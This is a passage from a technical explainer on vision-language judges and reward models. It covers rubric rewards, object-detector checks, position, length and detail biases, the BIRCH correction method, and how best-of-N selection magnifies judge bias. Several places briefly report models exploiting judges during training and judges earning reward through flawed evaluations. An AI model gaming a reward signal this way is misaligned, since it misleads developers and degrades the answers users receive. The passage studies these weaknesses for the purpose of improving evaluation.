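The developers also gave the rubrics to models that had no part in the training. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on 36.9% of the *VL-RewardBench* pairs with its own rubrics, 52.3% with rubrics from a version of the judge trained without the rubric reward, and 54.1% with rubrics from the fully trained judge. Most of the improvement therefore came from the rest of the training, which included rewards for the verdict but not for the rubric. This weakens the argument that such training leaves rubrics useless to other models.

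A useful rubric can also have little to do with the image. For example, a criterion that favors detail will lead the proxy to the correct answer whenever the more detailed answer is better. The proxy is also given the image and both answers, so it might choose correctly without help from the rubric, and the judge would still earn the reward.

False statements about the image are more likely to appear in the evaluation, which the proxy never sees. In the harbor example, the judge could write a sensible rubric that makes the correct number of boats the top criterion. The proxy would follow it, count three boats and choose Answer 1. If the judge also chose Answer 1, it would earn the full reward even if it wrote in its evaluation that Answer 2 mistakes a lighthouse for a boat.

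One result offers some support for the concern about rewarding verdicts alone. A proxy that learned only by imitating good evaluations produced a judge with 75.2% accuracy on *VL-RewardBench*, compared with 73.4% when the proxy also had reinforcement learning on verdicts. The developers suggest that the additional training taught the proxy to reach correct verdicts through flawed evaluations. They found the same pattern when they used two existing reward models as proxies. But the differences are under two percentage points, and the developers didn't check the evaluations for errors.

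### Checking statements with an object detector

*VL-GenRM* uses a vision expert, a model that specializes in one visual task. Its expert is an object detector, which identifies objects in an image and marks their positions. The detector gives the developers a source of information about the image besides the vision-language model that wrote the text.

The developers start with good answers and have a weak vision-language model write worse ones. A program compares the objects mentioned in each worse answer with the list of objects a detector found in the image. In one example, the answer describes a giraffe eating leaves while a lion lies in the background. The detector finds no lion, so the developers keep the answer as an example of a hallucination. If all the objects in an answer are present, a stronger vision-language model checks whether the answer is correct. The developers replace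 correct ones and create more wrong answers by changing objects in good answers.

The stronger model then writes a rationale for each answer, using the detector's list as part of its input. The instructions limit the rationale to missing key objects and serious errors, which gives the model fewer opportunities to invent details.

Unlike the other two methods, this one checks some statements against the image, but it covers a limited range of facts. In another example, a wrong answer describes a man on a surfboard, and the rationale corrects it by stating that he is "sitting in a boat". A detector can confirm that there is a man and a boat, but may not be able to tell whether he is sitting. Errors about actions, small text or the relation between objects could pass unnoticed.

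The detector can also be wrong. If it misses a real lion, the developers keep a true description as an example of a hallucination, and the judge learns to reject it. The detector's list informs the rationales, but the developers run the object check only on the answers, so the stronger model can still ignore the list or add a false detail when it writes a rationale. In later rounds, the judge trains on its own rationales, which the developers select by how clearly they separate the good answer from the bad one. This again tests whether a rationale helps predict the label.

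## Why does the order of the answers change the verdict?

A pairwise judge reads two answers one after the other, and swapping them can change both its rationale and its verdict. This is position bias, a preference for an answer because of its place in the prompt. It matters most when the judge would otherwise rate the two answers about equally, because even a mild preference for one position can then decide the comparison.

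When researchers tested small open vision-language judges on charts, swapping the order of the answers changed 36% to 79% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Judging both orders and averaging the results can cancel the bias, but it doesn't make the judge better at telling which answer the image supports.

### How researchers measure position bias

The usual test comes from work on text-only judges. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice, producing pairs of very similar answers. Three judges compared each pair in both orders. A judge is consistent on a pair if it gives the same result both times. Otherwise, it favors either the first slot or the second. The table gives the results in percent.

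| Judge | Consistent | Favors first slot | Favors second slot | Invalid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8 | 75.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2 | 50.0 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 | 65.0 | 30.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |

A judge that chose at random would change its verdict half the time when the answers were swapped, so low consistency alone doesn't prove position bias. But random changes should favor both slots equally, so a better measure is how much more often changed verdicts favor one slot than the other. By this measure, leaving ties aside, an answer judged by GPT-4 was 25 percentage points more likely to win when it came first than when it came second.

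Vision-language judges also contradict themselves when the same comparison is repeated in the same order. Chen and colleagues repeated each comparison six times and found an average consistency of 83.6% for GPT-4V and 78.1% for Gemini. A swap test therefore needs a control in which the judge sees the same order twice.

### Why weak evidence exposes the bias

A simple model illustrates how a fixed preference for one answer position can strongly affect the verdict on some pairs and barely affect it on others. The model isn't meant to describe what happens inside a judge.

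Let s be the judge's preference for answer A, based on everything except its position, and let b be the advantage of coming first. The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability that A wins divided by the probability that B wins:

log-odds for A = s + b when A is first

log-odds for A = s − b when A is second

Suppose s = 0.3 and b = 0.8. A then wins with probability 0.75 when it is first and 0.38 when it is second. The judge slightly prefers A, but it usually chooses whichever answer comes first. If the two verdicts are independent, it will pick the same answer in both orders on 44% of such pairs, the first slot both times on 47%, and the second slot both times on 9%.

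If the judge instead considers A clearly better, with s = 3 and b still 0.8, A wins with probability 0.98 when it is first and 0.90 when it is second, and consistency rises to 88%. The same bias now rarely changes the outcome.

Some judges always output their more probable verdict. In the model, such a judge changes its choice after a swap only if s lies between −b and b.

A hard-to-read image could expose the bias in the same way as two answers of similar quality, since either can leave the judge with little evidence for preferring one answer. This may have happened in the zip code example from the first section, where the judge chose the first answer.

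However, s also includes clues in the wording. A judge that can't read the image may still strongly prefer the more detailed answer and so choose it in both orders. Its verdicts can therefore be highly consistent even when its visual grounding is poor.

### Does order matter more when the answers are close?

Text-only judges sometimes change their verdict when the order of the answers is swapped. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers by GPT-3.5 with those of three other models. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 67.5% of pairs when the other model was Claude-v1, which performed about as well as GPT-3.5, on 73.8% when it was Vicuna-13B, and on 98.8% when it was LLaMA-13B, a much weaker model. With about 80 questions per comparison, the first two figures are too close to separate, but the rise to 98.8% is clear.

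Consistency also varied by type of question. Judges were consistent on 86% of questions in each of mathematics and coding, but on only 42% in writing and 36% in humanities. This fits the model if differences between mathematical answers usually seem clearer to a judge, whether or not it picks the right one.

To test the prediction about images, researchers could blur the same images by increasing amounts and leave the answers unchanged. If the model is right, coming first should help an answer more as the image becomes harder to read. The answers should have similar lengths and styles, because otherwise length or style could decide the verdict instead of position.

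### Measurements on vision-language judges

*MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen et al., 2024) reported position bias in two early open models, LLaVA and CogVLM, which consistently preferred answers in one position when comparing pairs. When LLaVA ranked several answers and the prompt contained a sequence such as "ABCD", it repeated that sequence in 88.2% of its responses. The repeated sequence is useless as a ranking either way, but it may reflect copying rather than a preference for earlier answers.

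The researchers suggest that these models had trouble following complex instructions and relied on the structure of the prompt instead. The other judges wrote an analysis before giving a verdict, but these two couldn't manage that and gave only the verdict. Their results may therefore be weak evidence about judges that write a rationale.

In *Judging the Judges*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters as judges on questions and captions about charts. The judges compared answers by Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku and had to explain each choice. The researchers then swapped the order of the answers and checked whether the decision changed. They report position bias for the ten models that usually followed the required output format. The table also shows how often each judge agreed with reference verdicts by GPT-4o and a larger version of LLaVA-Critic,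 averaged over the three sets of charts. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Position bias | Agreement with reference verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 35.8 | 64.8 |
| InternLM-XComposer2.5-7B | 35.9 | 70.7 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 39.6 | 78.6 |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 42.5 | 57.0 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 45.5 | 51.5 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 50.6 | 49.9 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 59.6 | 56.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 71.9 | 28.1 |
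| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 77.0 | 75.4 |
| XGen-MM-Phi3 | 79.2 | 72.6 |

Even the best of these judges changed its decision on more than a third of pairs when the order of the answers changed. Some of these changes may be random, so the figures probably overstate the effect of position.

The results for LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B seem inconsistent. If the model changed its choice on 77% of pairs when the answers were swapped, it could match the reference in both orders on at most 23% of pairs, and in only one order on the rest. Its average agreement over both orders could then be at most 23% + 77%/2, or 61.5%, but the reported agreement is 75.4%.

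If both figures cover the same pairs, this judge must have done better in the original order, and its agreement in the reverse order would be at most 48%. Perhaps the better answer was usually in the position the judge favored. The reference judges may also have favored that position, in which case some of the agreement reflects a shared bias. The same reasoning applies to XGen-MM-Phi3. Accuracy measured in a single order can therefore greatly overstate how well a biased judge performs.

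The swap test in *MM-JudgeBias* covers 200 samples and five more recent judges. Lee and colleagues gave each judge two high-quality responses, then swapped their order and checked whether its preference changed. Robustness varied widely, and the judges were even more sensitive to length than to order. Under the model, position bias should be especially visible when both responses are good, so the same judges might be more stable when one answer is plainly worse.

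### Do all judges favor the same slot?

Most of the text-only judges favored the first slot, but this preference could change with the prompt. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the two assistants in the prompt, the share of cases in which Claude-v1 favored the first slot fell from 75.0% to 11.2%, while the share for the second rose from zero to 28.7%. They concluded that Claude-v1 had partly been favoring the name "Assistant A". Adding three worked examples to the prompt moved GPT-3.5's preference from the first slot to the second.

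The measurements on vision-language judges show how often order changes the verdict, but they don't establish which position these judges favor or whether they all favor the same one. Developers therefore can't apply a standard correction, such as a small penalty for the first answer. They would have to measure the bias for each judge and prompt.

The cause isn't settled. Zheng and colleagues suspect the training data or the way language models process text from left to right. These models can take the first answer into account when processing the second, but not the reverse. The two positions are therefore not equivalent, although this doesn't explain why a judge would favor one in particular.

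Training data could create a preference more directly. If the better answer came first in 69% of the training pairs and a judge learned only this frequency, it would favor the first slot with b = 0.8, as in the example above.

### Correcting for order when using a judge

The easiest remedy is to tell the judge to ignore the order. Zheng and colleagues' standard prompt included this instruction, but the judges were still biased. Removing it and several other instructions lowered GPT-4's consistency only from 65.0% to 62.5%.

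Judging both orders works better. If the judge's probabilities are available, developers can average the log-odds:

½ [(s + b) + (s − b)] = s

Averaging over both orders cancels the bias, and in the first example A wins with probability 0.57, but this takes twice as many judgments. The cancellation is exact only if coming first gives the same advantage in both orders. Suppose coming first gives a long answer an advantage of 1.0 but a short one only 0.4. If A is the long answer, the average is s + 0.3, so part of the bias remains.

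If only verdicts are available, developers can declare a winner when the judge chooses the same answer in both orders and a tie otherwise. Zheng and colleagues used this rule in their main experiments. In the first example, A would win 28% of the time, B would win 16%, and 56% of comparisons would end in a tie. The rule is a cautious way to compare two models, but it is less useful in best-of-N selection, where the system must return one answer even after a tie.

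Randomizing the order needs no extra judgments. Over many comparisons, neither model benefits from its position, so the method suits evaluations with hundreds of questions. But it doesn't correct individual verdicts, and it can hide differences between models. With s = 1 and b = 3, an unbiased judge would choose A 73% of the time, while the biased judge in random order would choose it only 55%. Repeating the judgment in one order and taking a majority vote doesn't help, because the bias is the same in every vote.

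Worked examples in the prompt raised the consistency of all three text-only judges. GPT-4's rose from 65.0% to 77.5%, and Claude-v1's from 23.8% to 63.7%. But the longer prompts made each call four times as expensive, and GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as before. Chen and colleagues also found that several examples reduced position bias in vision-language judges.

### Training judges to ignore order

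Correcting the bias during training avoids having to judge everything twice. In *R1-Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language judge on 200,000 preference pairs. They shuffled the answers so that each slot contained the better one equally often, which means the judge gains nothing by favoring one slot. But shuffling doesn't directly penalize a preference the model already has from earlier training.

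*R1-Reward* also uses a consistency reward, which sounds like a remedy for position bias but has a different purpose. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the judge sometimes concluded in its rationale that the second answer was better and then chose the first. They had another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, check whether the verdict matched the rationale:

reward = verdict reward × (1 + 0.5 × consistency reward) + 0.5 × format reward

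If each part of the reward is either 1 or 0 and the format is right, a correct verdict earns 2 when it matches the rationale and 1.5 when it doesn't. A wrong verdict earns 0.5 whether or not it matches the rationale.

The consistency reward could reduce position bias that affects only the final choice, but not bias that has already shaped the rationale. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 compared answers by GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B. When GPT-3.5's answer came first, GPT-4 called it more detailed and chose it. When Vicuna's came first, GPT-4 chose Vicuna's. If the rationales favor whichever answer comes first, they can match the verdict in both orders and earn the reward each time.

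The finished judge was right on 71.9% of the pairs in *VL-RewardBench* and 82.2% in *Multimodal RewardBench*. These scores reflect the whole training method, so they don't show how much balancing the slots contributed. The training data also includes RLAIF-V, which overlaps with *VL-RewardBench*.

*GenAlign*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes generative reward models as having "severe position bias" and requiring heavy computation. It addresses the bias more directly, by adding an online position debiasing mechanism to reinforcement learning. Its judge also writes explicit criteria for each comparison. The paper reports state-of-the-art accuracy in predicting preferences, but that result alone doesn't show how much was due to the debiasing rather than the criteria or the rest of the training.

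One general way to correct for order during reinforcement learning is to show the judge each pair in both orders and reward it only if it is right both times. Suppose A is the better answer and s = 0.3. The judge earns this reward 28% of the time if b = 0.8 and 33% of the time if b = 0, so reducing the bias clearly increases the reward. If the judge were instead rewarded for single verdicts in random order, removing the bias would raise its accuracy only from 56% to 57%. The stricter reward doubles the number of judgments during training but requires no extra judgments when the judge is used.

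### Consistent and still wrong

All these methods aim to reduce the effect of b, but a judge can also be wrong because of s. Suppose a photograph shows three boats. Answer A correctly says three, while Answer B gives a long, confident description of four. The judge strongly prefers B (s = −2) and has only a slight position bias (b = 0.3). It will choose B in both orders 77% of the time and A in both orders about 1% of the time. Averaging the log-odds over the two orders gives −2, so A still has only a 0.12 probability of winning.

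Zheng and colleagues' results on mathematics suggest that a judge can give the same verdict in both orders and still be wrong. Judges were consistent on 86% of mathematics questions. Yet in a separate test of ten such questions, with the answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgments. This fell to 3 of 20 when the judge received its own independently generated solution as a reference, which gave it information about the right answer that swapping the order could not.

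For a vision-language judge, s combines evidence from the image with every other reason to prefer an answer, including its length, tone and level of detail. These features stay with the answer when the order changes, so a judge that always chose the longer answer would pass a swap test perfectly.

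## Why do judges favor long and detailed answers?

A judge can assess how detailed an answer is from the text alone, but it needs the image to check whether the answer is true. In much human-labeled data, the more detailed answer is better more often than not, so a judge that favors detail will often be right. These two facts are a plausible explanation for the preference, although researchers have measured it much better than its causes.

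Judges favor detail as well as length. When Zou and colleagues made the two answers in each pair nearly equal in length, GPT-4o was still 44.6 percentage points more accurate where the better answer was also the more detailed one.

### Length, detail and fluency

A judge has a length bias when it prefers the longer answer and the answer's quality doesn't justify that preference. Informativeness bias is a preference for the more detailed answer. Zou and colleagues use "informativeness" for the facts, explanations, context or examples that an answer adds to a minimal reply.

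Suppose a photograph shows a red car, and the question is what color the car is. "The color of the car in this photograph is red" is longer than "red" but no more informative. "Blue, with a roof rack and a dented door" is more informative than "red" but wrong. Fluency, or how smoothly an answer reads, is a separate property that both short and long answers can have.

Preferring the more complete answer is often justified. In one pair from *VL-RewardBench*, the question is which of several animals is present. One answer is "Boar", while the other adds that the boar is foraging at a feeding station in a dark forest. People preferred the second answer, which is reasonable if the extra details are true.

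A judge's preference for detail becomes a bias when extra detail outweighs an error. In one example, the request is for a detailed description of a black cat on a black laptop. One answer is brief and accurate, while the other describes more of the cat's features but calls the laptop silver. Phi-4-Multimodal, an open model from Microsoft, chose the second answer. Its rationale counted the silver color in that answer's favor, as one of the details the first answer had missed.

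### Why a judge might rely on detail

One likely source of this bias is human preference data. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, annotators preferred the more detailed answer in 68% of pairs, despite instructions to disregard length. They may have ignored length but valued the additional information. When a question asked for the make of a car, they preferred an answer that also described Volkswagen as a German multinational with a wide range of vehicles. Stronger models may also write answers that are both more accurate and more detailed, in which case detail would correlate with accuracy without contributing to it.

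A judge trained on such labels can learn to use detail as a clue, but moderately clear visual evidence should be enough to override it. Odds of 68 to 32 favor the more detailed answer by about 2 to 1. If the image favored the less detailed answer by 3 to 1, and the two pieces of evidence were independent, the combined odds would favor the less detailed answer by about 1.4 to 1.

Training on preference pairs could teach judges to favor either longer or shorter answers, depending on the dataset. The longer answer is usually better in RLHF-V but usually worse in POVID.

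Rating instructions that ask for depth and detail may add to the problem. Zou and colleagues point out that of the usual criteria (accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail), only accuracy requires the image. If a judge scored each criterion from 1 to 5 and added up the scores, a false answer that scored three points lower than a correct one on accuracy but one point higher on each of the other four criteria would win by a point. Judges usually give an overall verdict without adding up scores, so we don't know how much weight each criterion gets.

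If correctness is harder to judge because it requires the image, judges should also rate it less reliably than informativeness. Laskar and colleagues had small open judges rate chart captions from 1 to 5 on separate criteria and compared the ratings with those of a larger version of LLaVA-Critic. For captions about a chart's type, title and axes, all ten judges in the comparison gave ratings closer to the larger model's on informativeness than on factual correctness. LLaVA-Critic-7B's ratings differed from the larger model's by 0.3 points on informativeness and 0.6 on correctness.

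The reported differences between criteria were not statistically significant, but all ten judges differed in the same direction, which would be surprising by chance. However, informativeness ratings may simply vary less from caption to caption, which would make them easier to match.

A judge can also rely on text instead of the image. In an example from *MM-JudgeBias*, an answer misidentifies a travel bag that attaches to luggage as a laptop or tablet bag. The judge assessed this answer correctly at first, but accepted it after the researchers added a detailed description of the image to the question, citing the description's mention of a "flat, rectangular shape". Here the detail was in the question, but details in a candidate answer could have a similar effect.

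### Making an answer longer without adding content

Length bias was already known in text-only judges such as the one in AlpacaEval, where a model could win far more often by giving detailed responses. To correct for this, Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression that estimates how much the difference in length contributes to the judge's preference, then calculated the win rate the model would have if both responses were equally long. This corrects a model's average score but does not help the judge decide which of two particular answers is right.

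A more direct test is to lengthen an answer while keeping its meaning the same. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 do this without access to the image. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4V then scored the longer versions 0.6 points higher on average, and Gemini scored them 0.75 points higher.

GPT-4 could not see the image, so it could not add correct visual details missing from the original answer. But it may have improved the wording or made the reasoning easier to follow, so length alone may not explain the higher scores. The two judges are also long out of date.

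Lee and colleagues tested more recent judges with a cleaner comparison. They manually added redundant sentences to 200 answers without changing the meaning. Five judges then compared each original with its padded version, in both orders to control for position bias, and the researchers measured how often each judge preferred the original. Some judges strongly favored the padded version, which suggests that judges can prefer a longer answer even when the extra length adds no information.

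But this test can't measure how easily length outweighs a factual error, because the two versions have the same content. Even a mild preference for length can decide the comparison, just as a mild position bias can when answers are close. In the experiment by Cai and colleagues described earlier, generic filler made judges slightly stricter, but those judges assessed the correctness of one answer at a time rather than choosing between two versions.

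### Length bias in judges of charts

Laskar and colleagues measured length bias in ten open judges by checking whether a judge's wrong choices were related to answer length. They also tested whether judges notice when an answer ignores instructions. For each of 400 charts, they wrote a request with requirements for format, length and structure, then prepared two responses with similar content, only one of which met the requirements. The table gives both results in percent.

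| Judge | Length bias | Accuracy on the instruction test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 21.5 | 87.0 |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 21.9 | 93.5 |
| InternLM-XComposer2.5-7B | 24.5 | 54.0 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 27.2 | 73.0 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 37.4 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 55.1 | 13.5 |
| XGen-MM-Phi3 | 64.3 | 72.5 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 69.8 | 49.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 71.8 | 27.0 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 76.4 | 45.5 |

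LLaVA-Critic-7B had the highest length bias, although it also agreed most often with the reference verdicts. Both results can hold if the length bias figure is the share of a judge's errors that favored the longer answer, because a judge can make few errors and most of those errors can still favor longer answers. The published description of the measure is brief, so this reading is uncertain. If it is right, a neutral judge would score about 50% when the longer answer is better in half of the pairs, and the judges near 20% may lean toward shorter answers.

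The reference verdicts are another problem because they came from models rather than people. If the reference judges preferred a longer but worse answer, a smaller judge that agreed with them would count as correct. The measure could therefore miss any length bias that the smaller judges share with the reference judges.

The five judges with length bias above 50% averaged 41.5% on the instruction test, while the other five averaged 72.4%. Some of the test's requirements concerned length, so a judge that favors long answers might choose a response that is longer than requested. That could explain the gap, but some low scores may instead reflect a general difficulty with instructions, which also caused several judges to give verdicts in the wrong format.

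### Separating detail from length

Zou and colleagues tested whether judges favor length itself or the content that usually comes with it. They used the labels mentioned earlier, for which GPT-4o picked the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. GPT-4o was instructed to judge helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail, to ignore correctness, and not to declare ties. In samples of 100 pairs from each benchmark, people who also judged from the text alone agreed with GPT-4o on 91% of pairs from *MLLM-as-a-Judge* and 94% from *VL-RewardBench*.

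The researchers then split each benchmark into pairs where the better answer was more informative and pairs where it was less informative. They define the bias as the difference in a judge's accuracy between these two groups:

informativeness bias = accuracy where the better answer is more informative − accuracy where the better answer is less informative

Length bias has the same form:

length bias = accuracy where the better answer is longer − accuracy where the better answer is shorter

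Informativeness bias would be 100 percentage points for a judge that always chose the more informative answer and zero for one that was equally accurate on both groups. The table gives the results for *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, with accuracy in percent and bias in percentage points.

| Judge | Accuracy, better answer more informative | Accuracy, better answer less informative | Informativeness bias | Length bias |
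|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 | 32.9 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 82.2 | 29.3 | 52.9 | 26.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4 | 33.3 | 47.1 | 25.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 79.9 | 39.3 | 40.6 | 9.9 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 68.6 | 39.1 | 29.5 | 19.3 |

Informativeness bias is larger than length bias for every judge. The difference is clearest for Gemini-2.5-Flash, which has a fairly small length bias but a large preference for informative answers.

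To control for length more strictly, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o lengthen the shorter answer in each pair by repeating points or using more words, without adding information. They kept only pairs whose answers then differed by at most five words in length. The judges' informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points for GPT-4o, from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini-2.5-Flash, and from 60.2 to 36.7 for LLaVA-1.6-34B.

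Judges therefore still show a substantial preference for informative answers when the lengths are nearly equal. The measured preference may be somewhat too high, because padding an answer with repetition makes it worse. When the better answer is less informative, it is usually also the shorter one, so the padding may have given the judge a legitimate reason to reject it.

Zou and colleagues go further and call informativeness the root cause of length bias. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because it equalizes length but not informativeness. The padding test in *MM-JudgeBias* varies length while keeping informativeness roughly equal, and some judges still preferred the longer version. It seems more likely that length and informativeness each have some separate effect.

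### How strong is GPT-4o's preference for detail?

GPT-4o chose the more informative answer in 85.3% of the pairs where that answer was better and in 73.7% (100% minus its 26.3% accuracy) of the pairs where it was worse, a difference of only 11.6 percentage points.

The more informative answer was better in 68% of all pairs, but GPT-4o chose it in about 82%:

0.68 × 85.3% + 0.32 × 73.7% ≈ 82%

GPT-4o may have learned to favor detail from human preferences, but it favors detail more often than the labels justify. The benchmark barely penalizes this, because a judge that always chose the more informative answer would score slightly higher than GPT-4o.

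Accuracy depends heavily on how often detail is misleading. If m is the share of pairs where the better answer is less informative, GPT-4o's accuracy in percent is:

accuracy = 85.3 − 59.0 × m

With m = 0.32, as in the benchmark, this gives an accuracy of about 66%. With m = 0.5, it gives 55.8%, close to the accuracies of around 55% that Zou and colleagues found when they removed pairs to balance the two groups. GPT-4o would do worse than guessing if m were above about 0.6, assuming its accuracy within each group stayed the same, which may not hold for a different set of questions.

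The bias score alone doesn't measure how good a judge is, because a judge that chose at random would have no bias. Phi-4-Multimodal has the lowest bias in the table, but it chose the more informative answer 68.6% of the time when that answer was better and 60.9% of the time when it was worse. The difference is only 7.7 points, so Phi-4-Multimodal is even less able than GPT-4o to tell when the more informative answer is better.

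### Could something else explain the gap?

GPT-4o's accuracy was 26.3% on pairs where the less informative answer is better, and the other four judges in the table also scored well below 50%. Difficulty alone would not explain these scores, because a judge that couldn't tell which answer was better, and had no other preference, would be right about 50% of the time. Something about the more informative answers must have led the judges to choose them.

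Labeling errors could produce part of the gap. Suppose the more informative answer is better in 75% of pairs, and 10% of the human labels are wrong at random. The labels would then favor the more informative answer in 70% of pairs and the less informative one in 30%. About 25% of the labels favoring the less informative answer would be wrong, compared with under 4% of those favoring the more informative one. A perfect judge would therefore agree with 75% of the former and 96% of the latter, so it would seem to have a bias of about 21 points toward more informative answers.

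Zou and colleagues reviewed the labels and corrected those they considered wrong, which should reduce this problem, but the corrections relied on their own judgment. In one pair, the question is how many flags the image shows. One answer is that there are too many to count, and the other is 27. The researchers considered the first better because there are clearly more than 27 flags. That decision is sensible, but it also places the pair in the group where a preference for detail is misleading. Independent annotators who didn't know the hypothesis would provide a stronger check.

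Labeling errors are still unlikely to explain most of GPT-4o's result. A perfect judge would score 26.3% on this group only if almost three-quarters of the group's labels were wrong.

GPT-4o labeled informativeness and then served as one of the judges. If it favors a particular style of answer, it may label that style as informative and later prefer it as a judge, which would raise its measured bias. This is less of a concern because its labels agreed closely with people's, and judges from other companies also showed large biases.

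The labels also measure more than the amount of detail. The labeling prompt asked which answer was more relevant, complete and concise, so an answer could count as more informative because it seemed to address the question better. People may also have preferred some less informative answers for their brevity rather than their accuracy. The gap is therefore good evidence that judges favor answers that look helpful, but we can't assume that every pair in the second group contains one answer that is more detailed and another that is more accurate.

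### What about fluency?

Fluency is harder to isolate because making an answer more fluent often changes its length or clarity too. None of the four studies of vision-language judges in this section changes fluency while keeping both content and length the same. They therefore provide only indirect evidence for Ding and colleagues' claim that judges reward fluent but unsupported answers.

The closest test is in *MM-JudgeBias*, where Lee and colleagues had models score responses without the question or the image, to see whether judges give points for fluency alone. On average, scores fell by about 55% of the maximum possible decrease. The drop was almost 99% of the maximum for Gemini-3-Pro but only 14% for GPT-4.1 mini.

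However, a response can keep a high score for other reasons, such as correct arithmetic or a coherent argument. Two of the three retested judges usually declined to score these responses when they had that option. The test therefore shows that some judges will score a response without any context, but not that they reward fluency.

Lee and colleagues found that judges tended to give higher scores to their own answers, and Chen and colleagues found a slight tendency of this kind in GPT-4V but not in Gemini. This may be because a judge finds its own style of writing especially natural. But the judge may also be repeating its own misreading of the image, or its answers may be better than those of weaker models.

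Researchers could test directly whether fluency sways a judge by writing a plain and a polished version of each answer, with the same facts and the same number of words. People would first confirm that the facts matched. The judge would then compare a true answer with either the plain or the polished version of a false one. If it chose the false answer more often when that answer was polished, fluency would be the most likely reason.

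### Correcting the answers before comparing them

Zou and colleagues propose a method called BIRCH, which makes the judge check the details in both answers before it chooses. In an earlier experiment, GPT-4o had used its own answer as a reference, but it then rejected true details that this answer didn't mention. BIRCH tries to avoid this by building the reference, called the anchor, from the candidate answers:

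1. The judge revises each answer against the image. It corrects errors, removes claims that the image doesn't support and explains what it removed. In one example, it replaces "Boeing 747" with "a commercial airliner" and notes that the image doesn't confirm the exact model.
2. It merges the two revised answers into the anchor, leaving out repetition but keeping the valid details from both.
3. It compares the original answers with the anchor and the image, then chooses the better one.

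The method requires no training. The model completes the first two steps in one run and the comparison in another. On LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, the average time per pair rose from 3.87 to 7.47 seconds.

BIRCH raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 66.5% to 75.8% on *MLLM-as-a-Judge* and from 61.1% to 67.0% on *VL-RewardBench*. All eight judges tested improved on both benchmarks, by 2.6 to 9.8 percentage points. Stronger judges generally improved more, probably because BIRCH only works if the judge can find the errors in the answers.

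Extra computation alone doesn't explain these gains. In another test, the judges wrote a caption of the image and used it in the comparison. This also requires an additional run, but GPT-4o's accuracy on *MLLM-as-a-Judge* fell slightly, to 65.8%. A caption may leave out the detail on which the answers differ, whereas BIRCH directs the judge to the claims it needs to check.

With BIRCH, GPT-4o chose the more informative answer in 90.1% of pairs where that answer was better and 54.7% of pairs where it was worse. The gap between these rates rose from 11.6 to 35.4 points, so GPT-4o became much better at recognizing when the more informative answer was better. It also chose the more informative answer more often in pairs where that answer was better, so BIRCH did not simply make it avoid detail.

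But the preference for detail remained. GPT-4o was right on only 45.3% of pairs where the better answer was less informative, which is below chance. Its informativeness bias was 44.8 points, and its length bias was 20.3 points even though the BIRCH prompt told it to ignore length. The same prompt asked for depth, creativity and level of detail, which may have undermined that instruction.

The anchor might bias the judge toward the more informative answer. It keeps as much of the original wording as possible, so it will often resemble the answer that contributed more text. If the judge looks for overlap with the anchor, the longer answer could seem more accurate because more of it appears there. Researchers could test this conjecture by rewriting the anchor in new words or reducing it to a list of verified facts.

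Zou and colleagues asked GPT-5 to score the correctness of the anchors and the original answers. The original answers averaged 3.10 and 3.21, compared with 4.38 for anchors by Gemini-2.5-Flash and 3.74 for those by LLaVA-1.5-13B. This suggests that the anchors contain fewer errors than the originals. However, GPT-5 was judging detailed text, so its scores could reflect the bias under study. A human count of the false statements in the anchors would settle the question.

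The anchor can still contain errors. In one example, a chart shows that a TikTok user received 5,200 million likes. One answer gives this number, while the other gives 5.2 million and adds an explanation. GPT-4o wrote 5.2 million in the anchor, then chose the wrong answer because it matched the anchor.

An accurate anchor doesn't always help either. In one example, the question was what was inside the balloon a boy was holding. One answer was correct, a light gas, while the other was more detailed but left out the balloon's contents. The judge still chose the more detailed answer, even though the anchor was reliable.

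## What happens when such a judge is used to train or select answers?

When developers use a judge to select answers or train a model, they favor the answers it scores highest, and a disproportionate share of those are answers it overrates. A bias that changes few verdicts on a test set can therefore have a much larger effect on the answers people receive.

Imperfect judges can still help select answers. In 2024, using GPT-4o to choose among eight answers raised one model's accuracy on exam questions from 35.7% to 52.5%. But developers have seen models exploit judges during training, though the evidence for vision-language systems is mostly individual examples.

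### How selection magnifies a small bias

In this example with invented numbers, a model writes N answers to a question about an image. Their quality is spread evenly between 0 and 10, and one answer in ten contains a detail that the image doesn't support. The judge measures quality perfectly, except that it adds 2 points for the unsupported detail.

Without the bonus, the winner would contain an unsupported detail 10% of the time, however large N was. With it, the share is approximately:

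share ≈ 1 − 0.9 × 0.98^N

The bonus lifts 2% of all answers above 10 points, so the probability that none of N answers scores that high is 0.98^N. If none does, the winner is free of unsupported detail about nine times in ten. The table gives exact values, where "quality" does not take unsupported detail into account.

| N | Winner has an unsupported detail | Bonus changes the winner | Average quality of the winner |
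|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 0.0% | 5.0 |
| 2 | 13.2% | 3.2% | 6.6 |
| 8 | 23.4% | 13.4% | 8.8 |
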